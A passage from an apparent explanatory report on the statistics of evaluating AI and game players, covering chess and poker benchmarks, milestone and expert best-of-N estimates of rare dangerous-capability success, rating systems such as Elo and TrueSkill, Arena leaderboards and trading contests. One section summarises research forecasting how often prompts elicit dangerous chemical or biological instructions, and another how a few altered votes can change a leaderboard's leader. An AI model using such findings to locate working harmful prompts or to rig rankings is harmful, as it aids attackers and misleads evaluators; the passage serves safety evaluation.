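Regan and Haworth estimated that the chess engine Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at a level of about 2650 to 2700. That is strong enough to judge a player rated 2000, but world champions are rated around 2800, and a judge weaker than the player will mark some good moves as mistakes. Any systematic error in the judge's values biases a decision score, whereas correcting a result for luck leaves the expected score unchanged even if the values used are poor.

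Chess engines now play better than any human, so the judge's skill is no longer the main limit on scoring chess moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025) records language models' wins and losses and also uses one of these engines, Stockfish, to measure the quality of their moves.

The scores must also be proportional to what is at stake. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), the average result that players achieve from a position closely follows a logistic curve:

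expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

Here v is the engine's value for the position and a depends on the engine's scale. Suppose a is 1 and v is in pawns. Giving up a pawn in a level position lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.27, while doing so when six pawns ahead lowers it by only 0.004. An evaluator who averages pawns lost would count the two errors equally. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a test of language models' chess commentary, avoids this by converting engine values into winning chances before deciding which moves were bad.

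Averages can also hide the errors that decide games. *Playing Strength*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, describes the programmer Tord Romstad's observation that a player's practical strength depends mainly on the quality of its worst moves. A model that plays 39 excellent moves and then gives away its queen will lose the game despite its high percentage of good moves.

### PokerBench and actual win rates

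*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scores decisions in 11,000 hold'em situations, 1,000 from before the first shared cards appear and 10,000 from later in the hand. The correct answers come from solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies. GPT-4 chose the right action 66% of the time, and both the right action and the right bet size 54% of the time. A small Llama model reached 81% and 78% on the same two measures after training on similar situations. With 11,000 answers, the standard error of a score is at most half a percentage point. Matching that precision by playing would take a very large number of hands.

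To check whether the scores predict winnings, Zhuang and colleagues saved three versions of the Llama model during training and had each pair play 50,000 hands. The versions scored 59%, 66% and 78% on the stricter measure, which includes bet size. The best version beat the middle one by 25 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) and the worst by 51, and the middle one beat the worst by 35. With a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, the standard error of each margin is about 6 bb/100, so the order is clear. The scores predicted the size of the margins less well, since a 12-point gap in score came with a margin of 25 bb/100 and a 7-point gap came with 35. This was also an easy test, because all three players were the same model at different stages of the same training.

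In the only match between different models, GPT-4 beat the best Llama version by 22 bb/100, despite scoring far lower on the benchmark. But they played only 1,000 hands, which gives a standard error of about 41 bb/100. The Llama model could still be the much better player, so the result is little evidence against the benchmark.

Zhuang and colleagues' explanation of the loss identifies a gap in the test, whether or not it explains this match. GPT-4 often made an early bet that good players rarely make. The benchmark's positions all assume that both players have played well up to that point, so neither the test nor the training data covered the right response to that bet.

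Scores on static positions also don't measure how well a player mixes its actions or how much each mistake loses, both of which affect winnings. A solver might bet 60% of the time and check 40% in the same position to remain unpredictable. PokerBench counts only the more common action as correct, so a player who always bets gets full marks despite being easy to exploit. It also counts a fold that gives up a fraction of a big blind the same as a call that loses a whole stack. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* (Sattiraju, 2026) notes that PokerBench does not publish the value of each action, which an evaluator would need to weight errors by the amount lost.

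Sattiraju ran the benchmark on seven newer models. GPT-5-mini chose the right action 60% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 49%. These scores are below GPT-4's 66%, but GPT-4 had five worked examples in its prompt and the newer models had none, so the comparison is weak evidence of relative poker skill. A small Qwen model came last with 27%, but it scored highest in situations where calling was correct because it called almost indiscriminately. Sattiraju did not test whether the newer models' scores were related to their win rates.

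### Multiplying the stages of a task

In dangerous-capability evaluations, models often succeed very rarely. If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs 1,000 attempts on average to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods to estimate such rates with far fewer attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined both methods.

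The first, the milestone method, has three steps:

1. Divide the task into stages that the agent must complete in order.
2. Start the agent at each stage as though it had completed the earlier ones, and run it several times.
3. Multiply the success rates of the stages.

In symbols, if Mᵢ means completing stage i,

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of completing stage 2 after completing stage 1. Five stages at 50% each give 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

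Each stage succeeds often enough to measure, so the estimate is less noisy. In the example, 100 runs at every stage give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the overall rate, against 1.7 points for 100 runs of the whole task. Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone estimate never has the higher variance if the stages are independent and each gets as many runs as the whole task would. Part of the reduction in error comes from making more stage attempts. The milestone runs involve 500, while 100 full runs involve only about 194 because most of them fail early. Enough full runs to reach 500 stage attempts would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

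### How the multiplication fails

The formula is exact if each stage's success rate is the one the agent would have after reaching that stage by itself. A prepared starting point can change that rate. Suppose half of all runs begin with a plan that works at every stage, and the other half begin with a plan that always fails. Fresh starts at each stage succeed half the time, so the formula gives 3%, but the true rate is 50%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-stage version of this example.

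If an evaluator knows only that each of five stages succeeds in half of all runs, the overall success rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Testing stages separately can also overestimate success, because a starting state prepared by a human expert may be tidier than the agent's own work and make the later stages look easier than they are.

The milestone estimate is also wrong when the agent can skip stages. Suppose the agent tries a shortcut in 20% of runs and the shortcut works half the time, which produces success in 10% of all runs. The other 80% of runs follow the five stages and add 2.5 percentage points, so the true success rate is 12.5%, four times the milestone estimate.

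### Testing both methods against known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure directly, each with two to eight stages. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and GPT-3.5 for four. They ran each task 100 times in full and each stage another 100 times. The later stages started from the agent's own successful work instead of the human-written solutions that Phuong and colleagues had used.

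The method did well when a run counted as successful only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order, with one of the ten success rates falling outside its estimated range. When only the final answer mattered, as is usually the case in practice, seven of the ten fell outside. The table shows six of the tasks, and its last column is for expert best-of-N, Phuong and colleagues' other method.

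| Task | Final answer correct | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Gift-exchange puzzle | 48% | 32% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Search through files | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

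Two of the seven misses were small enough to be noise, since a success rate measured over 100 runs is accurate only to within several percentage points. The evidence of a downward bias is still convincing, because the milestone estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks. Many runs evidently reached the right answer without passing every checkpoint. The largest relative error, a factor of about 30, was on the only task where success was rare. Such tasks matter most for dangerous capabilities, but the measured rate on this one is based on only three successes.

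Expert best-of-N is for tasks the agent cannot complete even in stages. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th action on the list multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so picking the first halves the estimate and picking the third divides it by 12. The factors for all positions add up to 1, so they work as a rough guess at how often the model would choose each action unaided.

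The method penalises the model even when it needs no help. In the doubling task, GPT-3.5 had to keep doubling a number, and it succeeded in 96% of runs. The expert method estimated 0.4%, the formula's result when the expert accepts the first suggestion eight times (1/2⁸ = 1/256). Højmark and colleagues tried the method three times per task, with 16 suggestions at each step. The average estimate was too low on all ten tasks, even though they left out failed runs, and including them would have lowered it further.

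Simple recalibration can't fix this, because an easy task and a hard one can end up with the same estimate. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, halves the estimate without making the task harder. A correct method would weight each choice by the probability that the model would make it unaided, divided by the probability that the expert's selection produces it. A step that nearly every suggestion would complete should have a weight close to 1.

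Both methods reduce variance, but an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation, and more runs do not remove it.

### When failed attempts keep their progress

Even an accurate success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict what happens over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four stages. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten runs at every stage, and the reported upper limit on success in one complete attempt was below 1 in 2,700. That limit is so low mostly because the success rates for the four stages are multiplied together. Forty failed attempts at the whole task, analysed in a similar way, would give an upper limit of about 9%.

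The reanalysis calculates how many attempts at individual stages a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If the success rate is the same at every stage, ten failures at each mean that the rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it must pass all four stages in a row, and the limit is at least 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to 10.

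Agents that save files and notes are often closer to the second case. Even these limits depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check: that the agent can't skip a stage, and that it is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Another approach is to measure how success rates vary across many prompts or problems and extrapolate from that variation, since the average rate is not enough. If a model has a 50% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each leave about 0.1% unsolved. If its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but ten attempts leave about 9% unsolved because the remaining problems are mostly hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the general formula for a flexible family of such spreads. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language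 Models* (2025) fits a spread to a few attempts per problem to predict success over many attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from tested prompts to untested ones. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, even if the response it produced was harmless. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where the trend should be straight, fit a line to them, and extend it.

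Suppose one prompt in 100 works at least once in 10⁶ tries, and one in 1,000 works at least once in 10⁴ tries. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about once in 10¹·⁷⁸, or 60, tries.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

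Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is less relevant than whether a response is useful to an attacker. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and checked them for a key word. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. They did not test long agent tasks or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

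Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods for rare events from other sciences, and researchers have begun to do so. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies conditional probabilities, as the milestone approach does, but sets the stages automatically from a running score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that directs more sampling towards promising half-written responses and tracks how much probability each one represents, so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate.

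To apply these methods to a long agent task, evaluators would need a good way to score half-finished work, and this need is also the main obstacle to using AIVAT on agents. The direct evidence on milestone estimates comes from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and the 2026 reanalysis used results from Gemini 1.0. Evaluators could repeat Højmark and colleagues' comparison with newer agents on harder tasks, as long as the agents complete those tasks often enough to measure the true completion rate.

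## How do rating systems learn from a few noisy results?

Rating systems estimate the skill of many players at once from records of who beat whom. After only a few games, the better systems move a player's rating part of the way towards the results and keep track of how uncertain the rating is. How far the rating moves depends on assumptions about how much luck the game involves and how widely skill varies. Wrong assumptions can make ratings fluctuate too much or keep an exceptional player's rating too close to average.

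### Ratings and win probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each player i a single number, θᵢ, and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Elo ratings usually express the same relationship on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

In the Elo system, a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning, and a 52% chance corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.52/0.48), or about 14 points. The result of one win-or-lose game has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes 7.84 × 0.5²/0.02² = 4,900 games to distinguish 52% from 50% with 80% power. After n games against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points, which is 110 points after 10 games and 11 after 1,000.

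The traditional Elo system updates a rating after every game by adding K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With K at 24, a common choice in chess, beating an equal opponent gains 12 points. Because K stays the same however many games a player has played, the rating of a player whose skill never changes keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 46 points. Even after thousands of games, the rating is no more precise than an estimate from the last 57 or so. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, identifies Elo's fundamental weakness as treating every rating as equally precise.

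Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the AI leaderboard Chatbot Arena, reports that the site began with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the games at once makes their order irrelevant. But the fit can fail when there are few games. An AI model that has won all three of its matches has no finite rating, because a higher rating always makes that record more likely.

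### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is a prior, which describes what the evaluator believed about a player before seeing any results. Suppose true skill T varies across the field along a normal curve with average m and standard deviation τ. A player's observed average over n trials, X, equals T plus normally distributed luck with variance s² = σ²/n. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible T after seeing X is proportional to

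exp(−(T − m)²/2τ² − (X − T)²/2s²)

This is another normal curve, and it peaks where (T − m)/τ² = (X − T)/s². Solving for T gives

estimate = wX + (1 − w)m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight on the data, w, equals the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in observed results that comes from skill. The remaining uncertainty about skill has variance (1 − w)τ².

Suppose poker players' true win rates average zero with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and the standard deviation of a player's results over 100 hands, σ, is 90 big blinds. If a player wins 20 bb/100 over 10,000 hands, that result has a reliability of 0.24, so the estimate of the player's true win rate shrinks to 4.7 bb/100. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior is right, runs from −3.9 to +13.3. The raw result is statistically significant,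 at 2.2 standard errors above zero, but the player still has a 14% chance of having a negative true win rate.

Someone who wins only 10 bb/100, but over 100,000 hands, has a reliability of 0.76 and a higher estimate, 7.6 bb/100.

A badly chosen prior can overwhelm any amount of data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents in several games, includes a Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large ratings, which works like a normal prior. The fit averages the error over all matches but does not scale down the penalty, so extra matches never give the data more weight. The gap between the best and worst models is therefore only 0.6 to 9.9 Elo points, depending on the game, compared with 317 to 1,648 on the leaderboard. The order barely changes, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, and the paper uses these ratings only to profile each model's skills. They would be useless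 as forecasts, because they give the best model at most about a 51% chance of beating the worst.

### Glicko's rating deviation

Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD), a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the rating is. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* quotes Glickman's example of a player rated 1850 with an RD of 50, whose true strength is between 1750 and 1950 with 95% confidence. RD falls as a player completes games and grows during inactivity, up to 350, the value given to new players.

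In effect, each player's RD is the τ of their own prior. Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost* that players with large RDs typically see large rating changes. Suppose a newcomer with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350 beats an established player with the same rating and an RD of 50. The newcomer gains 175 points, and their RD falls to 248. The established player loses only about 5 points, because losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence about a well-measured player.

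### TrueSkill's update after a win

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, extends this approach to teams and to games with many players. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe each player's skill with a normal curve, N(μ, σ²), where σ is the uncertainty about that skill. A separate parameter, β, represents the luck in each game. A player's performance varies around their true skill with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins.

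For a two-player game without draws, let φ be the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. With W for the winner and L for the loser, calculate

c² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

t = (μ_W − μ_L)/c

v = φ(t)/Φ(t) and u = v(v + t)

The winner's μ then rises by vσ_W²/c, and the loser's falls by vσ_L²/c. Each player's σ² is multiplied by 1 − uσ²/c².

The quantity v measures surprise. It is 0.80 when the players have equal ratings, 0.06 when a strong favourite wins (t = 2), and 2.4 when the same favourite loses. An upset therefore moves the ratings about 40 times as far as the expected result does.

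New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or 8.33. The standard β is half of σ, or 4.17. When two newcomers meet, c² = 2 × 17.4 + 2 × 69.4 = 173.6, so c is 13.2. The winner gains 0.80 × 69.4/13.2 = 4.2 points. The table compares this with a game in which β is 25.

| | β = 4.17 | β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's new μ | 29.2 | 26.5 |
| Loser's new μ | 20.8 | 23.5 |
| Each player's new σ | 7.2 | 8.2 |
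| Predicted chance that the winner also wins a rematch | 76% | 53% |
| Chance that a player who is 8.33 points better wins | 92% | 59% |

In the luckier game, it takes about ten results to reduce the uncertainty as much as one result does in the other.

Xbox Live displays a player's skill as μ − 3σ, a level that their true skill almost certainly exceeds if the model is right. Newcomers therefore start at zero and rise only as evidence accumulates. After one win, the displayed skill is 7.6 with the standard β and 1.9 with β = 25.

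Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from a test version of Halo 2, a shooting game. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. The difference was larger when they tested each system on the 20% of games that the other rated closest, where TrueSkill was wrong 30.8% of the time and Elo 40.6%. Over the full set of small-team games, TrueSkill did slightly worse than Elo.

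### Choosing β

An evaluator can check β by comparing the predicted chance of winning a rematch with the actual rate. If people who win their first game win only 53% of rematches, a β of 4.17 is far too low. The evaluator can then try several values on past games and keep the one that best predicts games left out of the fit.

Only the ratio of β to the spread of skill matters, because multiplying β and all the skill values by ten changes no prediction. The standard ratio is 0.5, and the ratio in the example with more luck is 3. For a 1,000-hand poker match between players whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 bb/100, the ratio would be nearly 6. A poker leaderboard that used the standard settings and counted each match as a win or a loss would overreact badly to its first few results.

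Herbrich and colleagues found that games with more chance, such as UNO or a single game of backgammon, produced a narrow range of skill ratings, while realistic racing games produced a wide one. So after many games, the spread of ratings shows how much luck a game involves. A new player still starts with a σ of 8.33, which is much too large for a game where almost everyone's skill is similar.

*TextArena* (2025) starts every language model at TrueSkill's standard μ and σ and rates it across more than 57 text games. An evaluator without enough data to estimate β for each game should choose a value that reflects that game's known luck, then check whether other plausible values change the ranking.

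### Where the assumptions fail

Bradley–Terry and these simple rating systems assume that one number describes a player's skill. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, rated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for everyday chat with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502. For creative writing, it rated Claude first with 1,525 and Gemini fourth with 1,518. The difference between their ratings shifted by 32 points in Claude's favor, though some of that could be luck because the creative writing category has only about a sixth of the votes. An overall score depends on the mix of tasks. The same is true in OS Poker, a Softmax contest that ranks AI players on a single Elo ladder across four kinds of poker.

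Rating each player with a single number also assumes that skill is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the size of the advantage too. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must beat C 69% of the time. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. If they played each other equally often, they would all get the same rating, and the model would predict 50% for matches whose winner is certain. More games would make the ratings look more precise without correcting these predictions.

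If Bradley–Terry were exactly right, comparing every model with one fixed opponent would, with enough comparisons, give the same order whichever opponent the evaluator chose. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared such rankings with one based on all pairs. About 2% of pairs were ordered differently when Gemma 3 27B was the fixed opponent, and about 5% when it was GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of these reversals may be noise rather than real cycles.

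A language model with fixed weights is more likely than a person to have stable ability, but developers can change the model behind the same name. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards. Discarding old results is the simplest solution when a player may have changed. TrueSkill can instead add a little uncertainty to a player's rating before every game, and Glicko-2 increases the uncertainty when results are inconsistent with the rating.

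The usual confidence intervals assume independent results, but one voter may cast many votes that reflect the same tastes. If each voter casts ten votes and any two votes from the same voter have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as the calculation assumes, and the intervals should be 38% wider. Some dependence also creates bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit.

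### When a new model really is far ahead

A prior built from existing players may not suit newcomers. On Xbox Live, Herbrich and colleagues saw the whole distribution of skill drift below the prior when new players kept losing their first few games. AI leaderboards have the opposite problem. They keep old models, so a new flagship is usually much better than the average model listed.

Suppose ratings in a field have a standard deviation of 50 Elo points, and a new model's true rating is 200 points, or four standard deviations, above the average. Suppose also that it plays evenly matched opponents and its results reflect its skill exactly, with no luck involved. The table shows its estimated lead over the average.

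| Games | Standard error of raw estimate | Shrunk estimate | 95% credible interval | Estimate if the prior allows for jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 34 | −55 to 124 | 43 |
| 50 | 49 | 102 | 33 to 170 | 136 |
| 200 | 25 | 161 | 118 to 204 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 191 | 170 to 212 | 199 |

After 50 games, shrinkage has reduced the estimated lead to about half its true size, and the credible interval doesn't contain the true value. This error is expected from a method that is right on average across the field, since most newcomers who seem to be 200 points ahead after 50 games have been lucky. But it is a serious fault in a test meant to find rare exceptions. GPT-4 was such an exception, with the longest lead any model has held on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

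An evaluator can check whether the data conflict with the prior. If the prior is right, raw estimates after 50 games should have a standard deviation of √(50² + 49²) = 70 points around the average. A result at least 200 points from the average, or 2.9 standard deviations, should occur for about one in 230 newcomers. After 10 games, 200 points is only 1.7 standard deviations, so the check is of little use in a very small test.

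A better solution is a prior that allows for jumps from the start. In the last column, each newcomer has a 95% chance of coming from the ordinary field and a 5% chance of coming from a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points. This prior still shrinks estimates based on weak evidence, but its influence fades sooner when the results hold up. Centring the prior on the developer's previous model would also help. Evaluators should report the raw estimate alongside the shrunk one, so that readers can see how much the prior changed the result.

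Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, doubt that a normal prior suits a small number of language models. They ranked new models among six existing ones, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and gave each gap a prior probability proportional to its width. They had already run each existing model ten times on 50 questions, so they knew which questions separated weak models from strong ones. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each new model had a probability of at least 65%, but with ten or fewer it fell below 50%. The method can place an exceptional model above all six, but it can't estimate how far above.

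### How AI leaderboards calculate scores

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes to produce the scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it, and the fit reweights votes because the site shows some models more often than others.

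Many leaderboards calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the votes at random with replacement, refits the ratings each time and measures how much they vary. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, uses 100 redraws. LMArena (now Arena) replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula, which helped make its calculations more than 30 times faster.

The table shows the top of the Arena text leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

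| Model | Score and 95% interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

The intervals are close to those from the simple formula. For Gemini 4 Carbon, 1.96 × 347/√4,273 is 10.4.

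Scores also depend on how the site treats ties. Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls ratings together. On a version of the Arena board without tied votes, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1550 ± 13 instead of 1526 ± 10. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### Reading overlapping ranks

Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit. The rank spread is the range between these two ranks, and it is wider where more models have similar scores. An Alibaba model in 43rd place has the same ±10 interval as Gemini 4 Carbon, but its rank spread runs from 19 to 63.

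Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule counts too many models as tied. For example, the rank spreads of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, but their confidence intervals don't overlap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter convention, which treats models as statistically indistinguishable if their confidence intervals overlap. This also counts too many models as tied. Two intervals with half-widths h₁ and h₂ overlap if the gap between the scores is less than h₁ + h₂, but the margin of error for the difference is √(h₁² + h₂²), which is always smaller. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points, and their intervals have half-widths of 10 and 6 points. The intervals overlap because 15 is less than 10 + 6 = 16, but the margin of error for the difference is √(10² + 6²) ≈ 11.7 points, so the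 lead is statistically significant.

Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon is 4 points with a margin of error of 11.2, which is not significant. Carbon still has about a 76% chance of being truly ahead if the prior favored neither. By 22 November the lead was 7 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of direct comparisons. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 19,000 such comparisons.

The margin-of-error formula assumes independent estimates, but some leaderboards measure every model against the same reference, so their estimates are not independent. In one setting of the negotiation benchmark *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 scores 0.22 and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.13, with overlapping intervals of about ±0.09 each. Both scores are relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both intervals include the uncertainty about Gemini. That uncertainty cancels in a comparison between GPT-5 and Grok, so the evidence that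 GPT-5 is better is stronger than the overlap suggests. Readers need the interval for the difference between the two scores, which leaderboards could easily publish.

Leaderboards based on few matches can rarely separate the top models. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game, each model played between 3 and 15 matches. Even after 15 matches against equal opponents, a model's rating would have a standard error of about 90 Elo points, and the paper rightly calls its ranking preliminary.

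### How a handful of votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most affected the rankings. Removing two votes changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit because the fit gives them such a low probability.

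This matters little because each vote has a small effect. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one such loss raises its rating by only about 0.15 points. Two removals could change the leader only because the two versions were almost exactly level, with a gap far smaller than the standard error of about 5 points. The intervals already showed that first place was a toss-up. Sports rankings can be similarly fragile, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team.

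Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to added and reversed votes. In the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three well-chosen votes changed the leader, while changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the ranking. Moving the lower-ranked model's interval entirely above its rival's took 13 times as many changes, on average, as only swapping their ranks. Ordinary luck is more like the random changes, so intervals are a reasonable guide to it, but they protect much less against someone who deliberately adds or alters votes.

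The most robust ranking in both papers came from MT-bench, where expert judges compared six models on 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions may explain this robustness. The choice of models may also matter, since a ranking is harder to overturn when its top models are further apart.

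## What does winning a single contest show?

A contest in live trading or forecasting gives each entrant one result. Nobody can rerun two weeks on the stock market or a past election, whereas a chatbot leaderboard can always collect more votes. News reports concentrate on the winner, which makes the problem of luck worse, because the entrant with the best result is usually also one of the luckiest.

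### The winner's curse

Suppose six equally skilled traders enter a contest, and luck spreads their results along a normal curve. On average, the winner will finish 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, while a trader picked in advance will finish at the mean. The winner's expected lead over the mean is 0.56 standard deviations with two entrants, 2.0 with 27 and 2.5 with 100. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. DeRosa's chart of lucky coin-tossers relied on the same effect.

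If the entrants differ in skill, part of the winner's lead reflects skill. Shrinking each score towards the group average removes the expected luck, but only if the evaluator has a good prior.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement in the winner's score without using a prior. They draw a smaller set of tasks at random from a benchmark, rank the models again, and record how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 draws and scale it down to match the full number of tasks.

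On SWE-bench Verified's 500 coding tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their scores to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The error in the winning score averaged 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. A trading contest has no pool of tasks to redraw, so its evaluators have to rely on how much returns vary over time.

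### How long a trading record needs to be

The usual measure of a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, the average return in excess of a safe asset's return, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Investors generally consider a yearly ratio of 1 good if it is sustained over many years.

If a trader's yearly ratio is S and the record lasts Y years, the average return has a standard error of σ/√Y, where σ is the yearly standard deviation. The average is therefore S√Y standard errors above zero. It reaches the 5% significance threshold of 1.96 when

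Y = (1.96/S)²

For a ratio of 1, reaching statistical significance at the 5% level takes 3.84 years, and a test with 80% power takes 7.84 years. Over 17 days, the ratio would have to exceed 1.96/√(17/365), or about 9.1. Recording the account's value every minute instead of every day doesn't help, because the formula depends on how much time the record covers.

Suppose a trader with a true ratio of 1 competes for 17 days against five traders with no skill, all taking the same amount of risk. The skilled trader would win about 22% of the time, compared with 17% if luck alone decided the contest.

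### Alpha Arena

Seventeen days was the length of the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI company Nof1. It began on 18 October 2025 and ended on 4 November. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with leverage, meaning they could take positions much larger than their accounts. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) lists the final returns:

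| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
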